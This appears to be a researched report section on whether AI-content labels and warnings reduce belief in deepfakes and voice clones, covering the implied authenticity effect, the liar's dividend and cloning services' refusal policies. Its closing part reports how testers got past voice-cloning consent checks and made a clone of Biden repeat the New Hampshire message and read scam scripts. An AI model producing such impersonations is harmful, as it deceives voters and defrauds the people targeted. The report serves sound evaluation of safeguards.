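Even when a detector is right and a publisher adds a label, people may read the label without changing their minds about what they heard. Researchers who test labels have measured at least four outcomes: whether people notice the label, whether they accept that AI made the content, whether they stop believing its claim, and whether they still think worse of the person shown.

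In most experiments, labels convinced people that AI had made the content but only partly weakened their belief in what it showed. If Kramer had opened the Biden call with a notice that AI had made the voice, one voter might have missed it. Another might have heard it but assumed that the president's campaign was using an authorised clone, and so still believed the message. A third might have accepted that the president never asked anyone to stay at home, but still liked him a little less after the call.

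### A fake confession with a warning

The most direct test of attributed speech is *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). It reports three preregistered experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing.

The first two experiments used American participants and a fictional local official called John Carter. In a 60-second video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed one actor and replaced his face with another's. A control group watched the original footage with noise from a slot machine covering the incriminating words.

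Before watching the deepfake, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short explanation of the term. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone who has seen no real evidence.

In the first experiment, with 175 participants, people who saw the warning and the deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group, a large difference (d = 0.96). Among the warned participants, 53% judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group. The warned participants also considered him less suitable for public office (d = 1.02), so the deepfake had damaged their opinion of him as well as misleading them about the facts.

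The second experiment, with 275 participants, added groups who saw the deepfake without a warning, the genuine video, or a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table leaves out two groups who saw the genuine video after a warning.

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 63% |
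| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |
| Video with the confession obscured | −0.29 | 10% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine confession, raising the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, the deepfake raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. The remaining effect was moderate (d = 0.60), but each group had fewer than 50 people, and the plausible range for d is 0.14 to 1.05.

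The general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, but it did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. It apparently made them more cautious about the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they may lead people to distrust all video.

In the third experiment, 223 British participants watched a two-minute video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessed to eating meat. The researchers used generative AI to make the deepfake from a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. The warning cut the share of participants convinced by the video that Palmer had eaten meat from 88% to 56%. People who saw the deepfake with a warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 among those who saw the genuine video without one (d = 0.53). This experiment had no control group,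 so it cannot show how much the deepfake still influenced people who saw the warning.

Some participants relied on the video even though they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said so, and their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group. In the second, the 47 who accepted either kind of warning gave an average of 0.43, still above the control group (d = 0.44). Depending on the experiment, between 45% and 54% of the participants who believed the warning still relied on the video to reach a guilty verdict.

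Some participants who accepted the warning may still have had good reason to lean towards guilt. The researchers appear to have counted anyone who answered "maybe yes" when asked about a deepfake as accepting the warning. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the video is fake. The viewer would be 95% sure of Carter's guilt if the confession were genuine, and 50% sure without any evidence. The viewer's overall estimate should then be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 64%. This probably does not account for everyone, because some participants were surer that the video was fake, but the experiments may overstate how irrational people were.

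Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that the fictional setup may have confused participants. Carter and the scandal were invented, and participants had to treat him as real within the story but the video as fake. Some may have lost track of this and taken the bribe as part of the plot, much as cinema audiences consider a character guilty of a crime they have watched actors perform. The participants' written explanations gave no hint of such confusion, but the researchers say they cannot rule it out.

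### A false accusation

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger follow-up experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, by a team that included both researchers. All participants read an account of a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. The control group read only the account.

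The warning stated that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". In both experiments, warned participants still thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty than the control group did. The warning affected whether people thought the clip was fake much more than whether they thought Whittaker was guilty. In the first experiment, it accounted for about 27% of the variation in answers about fakery and 13% of the variation in answers about guilt, leaving aside differences due to the witness's accent.

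In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the clip had when the witness was a respected doctor and there was no warning. The warning lowered guilt ratings more when the witness seemed trustworthy, probably because people who distrusted her were already less convinced by the clip. This is mildly encouraging for ministers and newsreaders, whose voices a forger would choose because people trust them.

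Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because they had no other explanation of who was driving when the crash happened. If that is right, a label should work better when it provides another explanation.

These experiments tested warnings under good conditions, with the notice alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the clip began. Small, faint lettering in the corner of a campaign advertisement, like the label on the Talarico video, would probably have less effect. "Likely to be false" means the accusation might still be true, so participants who gave the accusation a little weight were not necessarily ignoring the warning.

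### Labelled deepfakes of President Biden

An older study, *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), seems more encouraging. Between 2021 and 2023, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues showed 204 people about fifty short clips of President Biden. To make the fakes, the lead author spoke the lines through a phone app that imitated Biden's voice, and software animated a photograph to match. A caption under each clip read either "Deepfake" or "actual video".

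Participants later saw the statements in writing and had to recall how the researchers had labelled each one. They were right for 94% of the fake statements and 84% of the genuine ones. Their opinion of Biden barely moved, from 3.68 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance.

But every clip had a label, so the study did not measure how well people would have done without one. Some of the fake lines were so outlandish that many viewers could have guessed they were fake, such as one in which Biden favoured giving the White House a more "politically correct" name. People who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling real and fake clips apart, which suggests that labels help least with believable fakes, where they are needed most. The title's claim about people who dislike the speaker is also weaker than it sounds, because a direct comparison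 by attitude to Biden fell just short of statistical significance. The finding rests on a later analysis that selected the best predictors from a long list.

The two sets of results can both be right, because Tenhundfeld and colleagues mainly tested whether people remembered the label. Many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants could say that the confession was fake but still used it to judge Carter. Viewers also had years of other information about Biden, but knew Carter only from a short introduction and a video. A label may therefore protect a president's reputation better than that of a town council candidate, whom most voters know only from a clip or two. Neither study tested that comparison.

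### Labels on images

Researchers have tested labels on still images with more people than labels on video. An image usually shows an event rather than quoting someone, so the results apply only indirectly to attributed speech. But the image experiments are large enough to compare different labels.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. Some participants saw the post with no label, and others saw it with one of several labels. After an unrelated task to distract them, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

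Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), ran a similar test on 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, half of them genuine news photographs, and judged whether the event shown had happened. The table gives the effects of individual labels in standard deviations, the same scale as d.

| Label | Study | Change in belief compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
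| "AI-Generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "False" | The same | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | The same | −0.27 |
| Made with AI and "could mislead people" | Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | −0.34 |
| "AI-generated" | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | −0.27 |
| "Misleading" | The same | −0.28 |

Every label reduced belief, but only slightly. In the German study, 0.27 standard deviations was about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100. Labels had less effect on what people planned to do than on what they believed. The Americans who saw "AI-Generated" were about as willing to like or share the post as those who saw no label, while those who saw "Manipulated" or "False" were less willing to do either.

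A Dutch experiment appears at first to contradict these findings. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) showed a representative sample of 1,018 people invented images about climate change or immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands under water and another showed refugees camping in a public park. Three groups saw a notice, from an AI system, fact-checkers or other users, saying that AI had made the picture and that the post's claim was misleading. A fourth group saw no notice.

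Across both topics, none of the notices made a statistically significant difference to how credible people found the image or whether they believed the claim, though the averages all moved in the expected direction. The AI notice lowered belief in the claim from 3.07 to 2.84 on a seven-point scale. That is about 0.12 standard deviations, close to the effect of "AI-Generated" in the American study. With about 250 people in each group, the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 0.17 standard deviations, so the experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably, and its results are better evidence of a small effect than of no effect.

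The only clear result in the Dutch study was for immigration, where notes from other users lowered belief in the false claims from 3.31 to 2.56 (d = 0.37). The notes worked best on people with strong anti-immigration views. People who distrusted fact-checkers also found the pictures less credible when other users had added a note. For a fake quotation from a politician, this suggests that a correction may be more likely to persuade the politician's opponents if it doesn't come from an official body. But the notes had no such effect for the climate images, and the researchers compared many subgroups, so the finding needs to be replicated.

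### Design and wording

The design of a label affects whether people accept it. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten designs on 911 people in August 2024. The designs varied in tone, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail. Each participant saw eight images of people, four genuine and four made or altered with AI, and rated how likely they were to believe AI had been involved.

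All ten designs raised that belief. The plain words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture raised it most, by about 0.45 standard deviations. Participants said they most trusted a different design, a longer description modelled on content credentials. None of the labels changed how willing people were to like, comment on or share the images.

The researchers had labelled genuine images as well as fake ones, so part of the labels' apparent success was that people came to believe real photographs were synthetic. The experiment shows that people tend to accept a label whether or not it is accurate. It measured only beliefs about how the images were made, not belief in any claim. *From AI labels to trust* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI label on videos considered them less authentic, but that the label had no direct effect on their trust, willingness to share or sense of risk.

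None of these experiments compared "AI-generated" with a plain denial such as "The minister did not say this", which would be the most useful comparison for attributed speech. The closest comparison is from the American experiment, where "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.13 standard deviations more than "AI-Generated" did. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was smaller and could have been chance.

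In Germany, the label "Misleading" did no better than "AI-generated". Pawelczyk and colleagues think people may treat any label as a general sign to be careful, without considering what it means. But the smaller text under both labels mentioned AI, so participants saw nearly the same message either way. A flat statement that a named person never said something is more specific than either label.

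Clark and Lewandowsky's warning came close to such a denial. The explanation after it said that deepfakes appear to show people saying or doing things they did not say or do, so a viewer who read both could work out that Carter had never made the confession. Even so, almost half of those who saw the specific warning in the second experiment judged him guilty because of the video. This is a reason not to expect too much from better wording, although Clark and Lewandowsky did not test the warning against a simple "AI-generated" label.

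The label "AI-generated" can also make people doubt accurate statements. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that American and British readers doubted headlines with this label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The readers assumed AI had produced the whole article. Someone who sees the label on an authorised English dub of a minister's speech may likewise assume AI invented the words.

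### Arguments and attributed words

Labels seem to have even less effect on how people respond to written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

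People generally believed the labels, including 95% of those told that AI had written the message. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by a statistically insignificant 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the messages' persuasive effect. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

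This result and the fake confession mean different things, though critics of labelling could cite both as cases where people knew that AI was involved and the content still influenced them. An argument gives readers reasons they can assess for themselves. If importing medicines would lower their price, that is true whoever points it out. A reader who learns that a machine wrote the argument, and has no reason to doubt its facts, does not have to change their mind.

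A minister's promise not to raise fuel tax matters to voters only if the minister made it, because only then can they hold the minister to it. A confession counts as evidence because people know what they have done and usually have strong reasons not to admit to a crime. Neither reason applies if software produced the words. An accusation attributed to an eyewitness likewise has no value as evidence if there was no witness.

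How people should respond to a label therefore depends on whether the labelled words were an argument or evidence. Gallegos and colleagues' participants could reasonably keep their new opinions about student athletes. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants should have returned to "impossible to say" if they were sure the confession was fake, so only the second study shows a label failing to correct an error.

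Political speech often mixes arguments with announcements. The lobby group's fuel-tax article might contain a sound case for the tax as well as the false announcement. A reader who learns that the announcement is false can still accept the argument but should stop believing that the minister has adopted the policy.

A famous name can also make an argument more persuasive. The experiment on policy messages did not test this, because none of its messages carried a real person's name. If readers accept an argument about medicines partly because they think a respected doctor made it, a label denying the doctor's involvement might well make the argument less persuasive. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have reassured people in a way that "AI-generated" would not. Older participants did respond less well to the message when they thought an AI had written it instead of a human expert.

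Earlier studies found larger effects. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, especially when the human was described as an expert. In another, people preferred vaccine messages they thought came from health authorities. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily predict whether it changes their views.

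Some of the other evidence, however, concerns belief itself. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. The review also reports that Ji and Zhang found an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. An AI label probably makes some messages slightly less persuasive, depending on the subject and on how much readers rely on the author.

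Little of the research on news articles isolates the effect of the label, though news ought to offer good evidence about quotations. A systematic review, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found ten studies of AI disclosure in journalism. Many of them changed the disclosure and the supposed author at the same time, so it is hard to tell which affected readers. Studies of general labels on articles also cannot show whether readers would connect the notice with a single invented quotation in an otherwise human article, as in the Ars Technica case.

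### The missing experiments on voices

Most of this evidence comes from pictures. The table adds up the participants in the main experiments on each medium.

| Medium | Participants | What the content was |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | 10,385 | Mostly invented events, some with well-known people |
| Video | 3,377 | Two fake confessions, a fake accusation and fake statements by President Biden |
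| Text | 1,601 | Policy arguments with no named author |
| Sound alone | 47 | Sentences read aloud, with no AI label |

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners heard 20 recordings, some genuine, some synthetic and some a mixture, and marked any parts that sounded artificial. Some recordings had a written label attesting to their origin, which is closer to a content credential than to an AI disclosure. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, though listeners who saw it spent about half a minute less on each recording. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect of the label.

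Published experiments on spoken disclaimers seem to be missing, or are at least hard to find. This is a serious gap because the European code and China's standard both call for audible notices. Regulators are relying on results from captions and written warnings.

Those results may not carry over to sound. A spoken disclaimer is harder to miss than small print, at least for a listener who hears the recording from the start. But the familiar voice continues long after the disclaimer ends. In listening tests by Lavan and colleagues, people were consistently inclined to call voice clones human, so a disclaimer has to counter the impression that the voice is real.

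In the accusation experiments, Spearing and colleagues gave their fake witness either a British or an Indian accent. British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. The researchers suspect that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. The warning worked about equally well with both accents, which suggests that a label can still help when flaws in the voice are hard to notice.

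An experiment on the Biden call would be fairly simple. Researchers could play the same cloned message to one group without a notice, to a second with "This is an AI-generated voice", and to a third with "The president did not say this". A fourth group would hear no message, so that researchers could measure how much the message still influenced people despite each notice. They could ask listeners what they had noticed, whether they thought AI had made the voice, whether they believed the president wanted them to stay at home, and what they thought of him. Asking again a week later would also be worthwhile, because the main experiments measured belief only within a single session.

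Such a study would need about 930 listeners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.13 standard deviation advantage for the denial over the plain AI notice. "Manipulated" had an advantage of that size over "AI-Generated" for images.

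## How labels affect trust in unlabelled and genuine speech

Labelling some clones can change how people judge other speech. Under the implied authenticity effect, users of a platform that labels clones may take a missing label as a sign that a voice is real, even though the platform may have missed a clone.

People learn from labels and news reports that software can copy a voice, so a politician caught on tape can more plausibly claim that a genuine recording is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. Partial labelling leaves room for this excuse because an unlabelled recording could still be a clone. If every clone carried a label, an unlabelled recording would have to be genuine.

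The missing label makes a genuine recording more believable, but awareness of voice cloning makes it less so.

### When a missing label should reassure

Labels often make it reasonable to trust unlabelled speech more, but only if they cover deceptive clones. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 clips of politicians, of which 900 are genuine, 80 are honest clones such as authorised dubs and open parodies, and 20 are deceptive clones. Without labels, 2% of the clips are deceptive.

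If a platform hosts 1,000 clips, including 80 clones from honest publishers and 20 from deceivers, 2% of its clips are deceptive. If only the honest publishers label their clones, the platform can truthfully report that 80% of its clones carry labels, but the deceptive share of unlabelled clips rises slightly, to 2.2%. If the platform also finds and labels 15 of the 20 deceptive clones, that share falls to 0.6%. Listeners can't tell which situation they are in, because nobody knows how many deceptive clones a platform has missed.

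### What experiments with images found

In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, one group saw labels on three of the six AI-generated images. A label lowered belief in the image it marked by 9.1 points out of 100, but seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 1.9 points, or 0.057 standard deviations.

Much of that increase may have been harmless. Belief in genuine photographs rose by 2.4 points, and belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points. The smaller rise could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two rises, so it is unclear whether labels made the unlabelled fakes more convincing.

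These figures can be used to estimate roughly what share of fakes a platform must label to lower average belief in fakes. If it labels a share *c*, average belief falls by 9.1*c* points because of the labelled fakes and rises by 1.9(1 − *c*) points because of the unlabelled ones. The fall is larger once *c* exceeds about 17%, or 11% if belief in each unlabelled fake rises by only 1.1 points. Instagram labelled only 14% of the AI images in Indicator's second test, so its labels might have slightly raised average belief in fakes. The estimate assumes that belief in each unlabelled fake rises by the same amount however many fakes are labelled, which nobody has tested.

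The effect also occurs with fact-checking labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings more believable. That increase was about a third as large as the fall in belief in the headlines with warnings. In the German experiment the ratio was about a fifth.

A larger study, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), tested true claims as well as false ones. Its 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the EU, each judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had real photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half the posts in each group made false claims. About a third of the participants saw no labels. The rest saw some images labelled "AI-Generated",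 and for some of these people the researchers deliberately put a few labels on the wrong images.

The researchers wanted to know whether people would respond to labels by thinking harder about every post or by treating a label as a sign of falsehood. The results mostly fit the second explanation. The last column of the table gives an equivalent case in speech.

| Post | Correct answers when labels were in use | Equivalent in speech |
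|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More | A clone of the minister announces an invented fuel tax |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer | An authorised clone dubs the minister's real speech |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer | Someone presents a five-year-old recording of the minister as today's |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear change | A broadcaster plays a genuine recording and describes it correctly |

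The changes were small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with labelled AI images and 82.1% of those with unlabelled ones. A rough calculation from the study's test statistics suggests that the two declines were also a few percentage points each. Overall, labels did not help people tell true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of that ability, where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

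The set-up may have encouraged people to treat labels as clues. The researchers told participants to look for false claims, then introduced the labels to those who would see them. Someone scrolling for entertainment might pay less attention to both false claims and labels. The study's feed also contained far more AI images with true claims than real feeds do, and the researchers had to write most or all of those claims by changing the captions of false posts.

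*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true, and labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

### What carries over to speech

The direction of these effects probably carries over to speech better than their size does. A news photograph usually illustrates a claim that readers could check elsewhere, while a recording of a minister may be the only evidence that the minister spoke. Misjudging whether the recording is genuine could therefore matter more.

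The misdated recording in the third row is a particular risk. A platform would be right not to label it as AI-generated, because the voice is real. But if listeners take a missing label to mean that the whole post is accurate, a genuine recording that is old or misleadingly cut becomes more persuasive.

People also need to expect labels before they can draw conclusions from a missing one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a related experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who told participants that AI had written some of the Airbnb host profiles they saw, although humans had written them all. This lowered trust only among participants who believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

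The effect may therefore be strongest on video platforms that display AI labels, and weak on the telephone, where most people don't expect a notice. It could grow on the telephone if automated callers routinely begin by saying that they are AI, because a call in a grandchild's cloned voice without that notice may then sound more human. These are predictions, since no experiment in this group used sound.

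### Politicians who call real scandals fake

The main evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments conducted with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript.

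Some participants then saw an invented response from the politician, while a comparison group saw none. In one version, the politician called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what to believe. In another, the politician called it false and blamed political opponents. The table shows the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations.

| Response | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
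|---|---|---|
| Says it is hard to know what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect in either experiment |
| Blames opponents | +0.21 | No clear effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

The effect on text was large enough to matter. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw one of the two false denials. In the last experiment, which measured belief more directly, the share who thought the politician had made the remarks fell from 44% to about 36%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable to the politician.

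Politicians who denied true stories were less successful when the evidence was on video, though the tactic sometimes worked. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons why blaming opponents worked on video in 2022 but not in 2021. More people had heard of deepfakes, the later experiment took place just after an election, and the participants came from a different survey company. The wording also differed between formats, since politicians in the video version had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text version only had to deny the story.

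But the support politicians gain by falsely calling a scandal report misinformation may have little to do with AI. One experiment compared this claim with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and the difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians could deny written quotations long before chatbots existed. The text results show that lying about a scandal can increase a politician's support, but they do not show that voice cloning has made such lies more effective.

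The false claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claims than after an apology, but this may be because the apology raised trust by confirming that the media had reported the scandal correctly.

A more recent experiment suggests that video may no longer offer much protection against false deepfake claims. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) compared such claims with an apology after participants had watched a video of a politician. According to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, more than 180 people took part, and the videos were genuine clips of politicians slurring their words as if drunk. Politicians who blamed a deepfake received higher ratings for competence, leadership and credibility than those who apologised, and more people thought the video had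 been manipulated.

However, apologising means admitting the fault, so the result does not show that a deepfake claim works better than saying nothing. Listeners might also expect slurred speech from faulty software, which makes the excuse unusually convincing. A clear recording of a politician insulting voters would be a harder test of the excuse.

None of these experiments tested audio alone. A voice recording offers more evidence than a transcript but, unlike a video, doesn't show the speaker's face or surroundings. The benefit of claiming that a genuine secret recording is fake may therefore fall between the benefits for transcripts and videos, and it has probably changed since 2022 as voice cloning has become familiar.

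### False accusations from other people

Someone other than the speaker can also call a genuine recording fake. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effect of such a claim on 788 Dutch adults in two surveys three days apart. Everyone watched a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, talking about the European Green Deal, a climate programme. Some then read a fake fact-check that said the video contained inaccurate claims, while others read one that called the video a deepfake made by the climate lobby.

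Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. An accusation that people first saw after three days also lowered its credibility. In an earlier trial with 108 people, credibility averaged 4.37 on a seven-point scale without an accusation, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake claim.

Participants in the main experiment found the deepfake accusation less believable than the claim of inaccuracy, but it damaged the video about as much. An accuser may therefore be able to damage a video by creating doubt, even if people are not persuaded that the accusation is true. In the first survey, the damage was greatest among people who considered climate change urgent, the video's natural audience.

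Some of the measured difference may be due to chance, because two comparison groups that saw identical material also differed significantly from each other. The accusations did not change support for the Green Deal, which people can judge without knowing whether one official recommended it.

A mistaken belief that something is synthetic may also harm whoever published it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. This belief reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about ten percentage points. People who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures, which could explain some of the difference.

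Platforms also mistakenly label genuine content as AI-generated. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" in 2024 after users complained that it had been applied to their real photographs. Of the 897 people who answered a question about such errors in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 34% thought it worse to leave an AI image unlabelled, 17% thought it worse to label a real one, and 47% considered the errors equally bad. If a politician's genuine speech were labelled as AI-generated days before an election, the mistake would be hard to correct in time. Someone could also cause this error deliberately by forging a watermark.

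### Documented denials

People were dismissing genuine recordings as fake before the current generation of voice clones. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts confirmed that they were real. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes an Indian politician who insisted that embarrassing audio clips were AI-generated. Research teams who examined the clips in 2023 agreed that at least one was genuine.

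More recently, viewers themselves have called real videos fake. According to the Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend*, so many AI-generated videos circulated during the 2026 Iran war that people wrongly identified some real ones as AI. Earlier, in March 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a glitch in an authentic video of Vladimir Putin led some supporters of Ukraine to call him a hologram.

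These cases show that people make false denials and accusations, but not how often these claims succeed. Masnick believes that false denials usually fail. The known cases would give that impression even if he were wrong, because a denial is listed as false only after someone has proved the recording genuine. When a false denial succeeds, people still describe the clip as disputed.

### Three remedies

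One remedy is to label nearly every clone. In the example of 1,000 clips, the extra labels would help listeners only if they went on deceptive clones rather than on more dubs and parodies. Even if a platform labelled 19 of the 20 deceptive clones, listeners would trust the remaining one more because the others were labelled. Its maker could exploit this by uploading many versions and promoting whichever one escaped a label.

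Another remedy is to label verified genuine recordings as well as clones, so that a missing label no longer suggests authenticity. This has some experimental support. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some true headlines, the extra trust in unlabelled headlines disappeared. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Human-made" might do the same for images, but did not test this.

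A "Verified" label on speech would have to mean that the named person had confirmed the words, since an impressionist's recording is also human-made. Such labels would have the same limits as signatures, so they would do little against the liar's dividend when a politician refuses to verify a genuine recording.

Teaching people that a missing label proves nothing would be cheaper, but it may not work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that participants still placed extra trust in unlabelled headlines after researchers had explained the labelling policy to them. People may understand the policy and still find unlabelled items more convincing.

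More forceful teaching about unlabelled speech could strengthen the liar's dividend. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos. A public campaign telling voters that any unlabelled voice might be a clone would make it easier for a guilty politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Advice to check a recording with a second source is safer, because it gives listeners an alternative to doubting everything.

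### Varying the share of fakes with labels

Most existing experiments compare no labels with one fixed pattern of labelling, so they cannot show how trust changes as labels become more common. A field experiment could measure this by randomly assigning a platform's users to groups in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of cloned speech is labelled. The researchers would need to add their own harmless clips, made with the speakers' consent, to know which ones were clones.

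If users know roughly how many clones carry labels, their trust in unlabelled speech should rise gradually from group to group. If they react only to the existence of labels, trust should jump at 25% and then stay level. In that case, a platform with low coverage would create nearly all the false trust while warning people about few of the clones, and might do better to wait until it could label more.

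The researchers could also vary which clones get labels. In some groups they would label clones at random, and in others they would leave the most misleading ones unlabelled, as happens when labelling depends on honest publishers. Later, some users in every group would see a speaker claim that a genuine recording is fake, which would show whether wider labelling makes that lie less effective.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.057 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 4,800 people per group if everyone judged one clip. They would need about 14,000 per group if the effect on unlabelled clones is as small as the German estimate for AI images. Only a platform could easily run studies of this size.

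## What refusal would prevent and what it would cost

A clip that a company refuses to make needs no label, and nobody has to wonder whether a platform missed it. But someone whom one company turns away may try another, or run a voice model on their own computer. The benefit of refusal therefore depends on the share of harmful imitations that people make with services able to refuse (*a*), the share of those that the services stop (*b*), and the share of the stopped users who succeed with another tool (*r*):

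share of harm prevented = *a* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose that 70% of harmful voice clones come from such services, that the services stop 80% of them, and that half of the people they stop succeed elsewhere. Refusal then prevents 28% of the harm. If nine in ten succeed elsewhere, it prevents less than 6%. These figures are invented, but they show why a strict policy at a single company may achieve little. If every company adopted the same policy, the share who succeed elsewhere, *r*, would fall, though not to zero.

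### How often voice services refuse

In 2024 most services would imitate a politician on request. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked six popular services for five false statements about elections in the voices of eight American and European politicians. It got a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%, according to Newsday. ElevenLabs already blocked some politicians' voices, but at the time only those of candidates in the United States and Britain, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. The company has since extended the block to officials and celebrities in general.

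Private individuals had even less protection. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked customers only to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers defeated that check. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, the only safeguard that NBC considered somewhat effective. Even Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address, Claburn reported, so an investigator might have struggled to identify who had made a clone.

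The evidence for 2026 is thinner. For the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students tested Speechify, one of the four weak services from the year before. They cloned a private person and a public figure who had not licensed their voice, and found no safeguard that protected either. They also made a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the New Hampshire message, two and a half years after the original calls. The service read out scam scripts too, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. The complaint was written to persuade regulators to act against one company, so it does not show how the rest of the market behaves.

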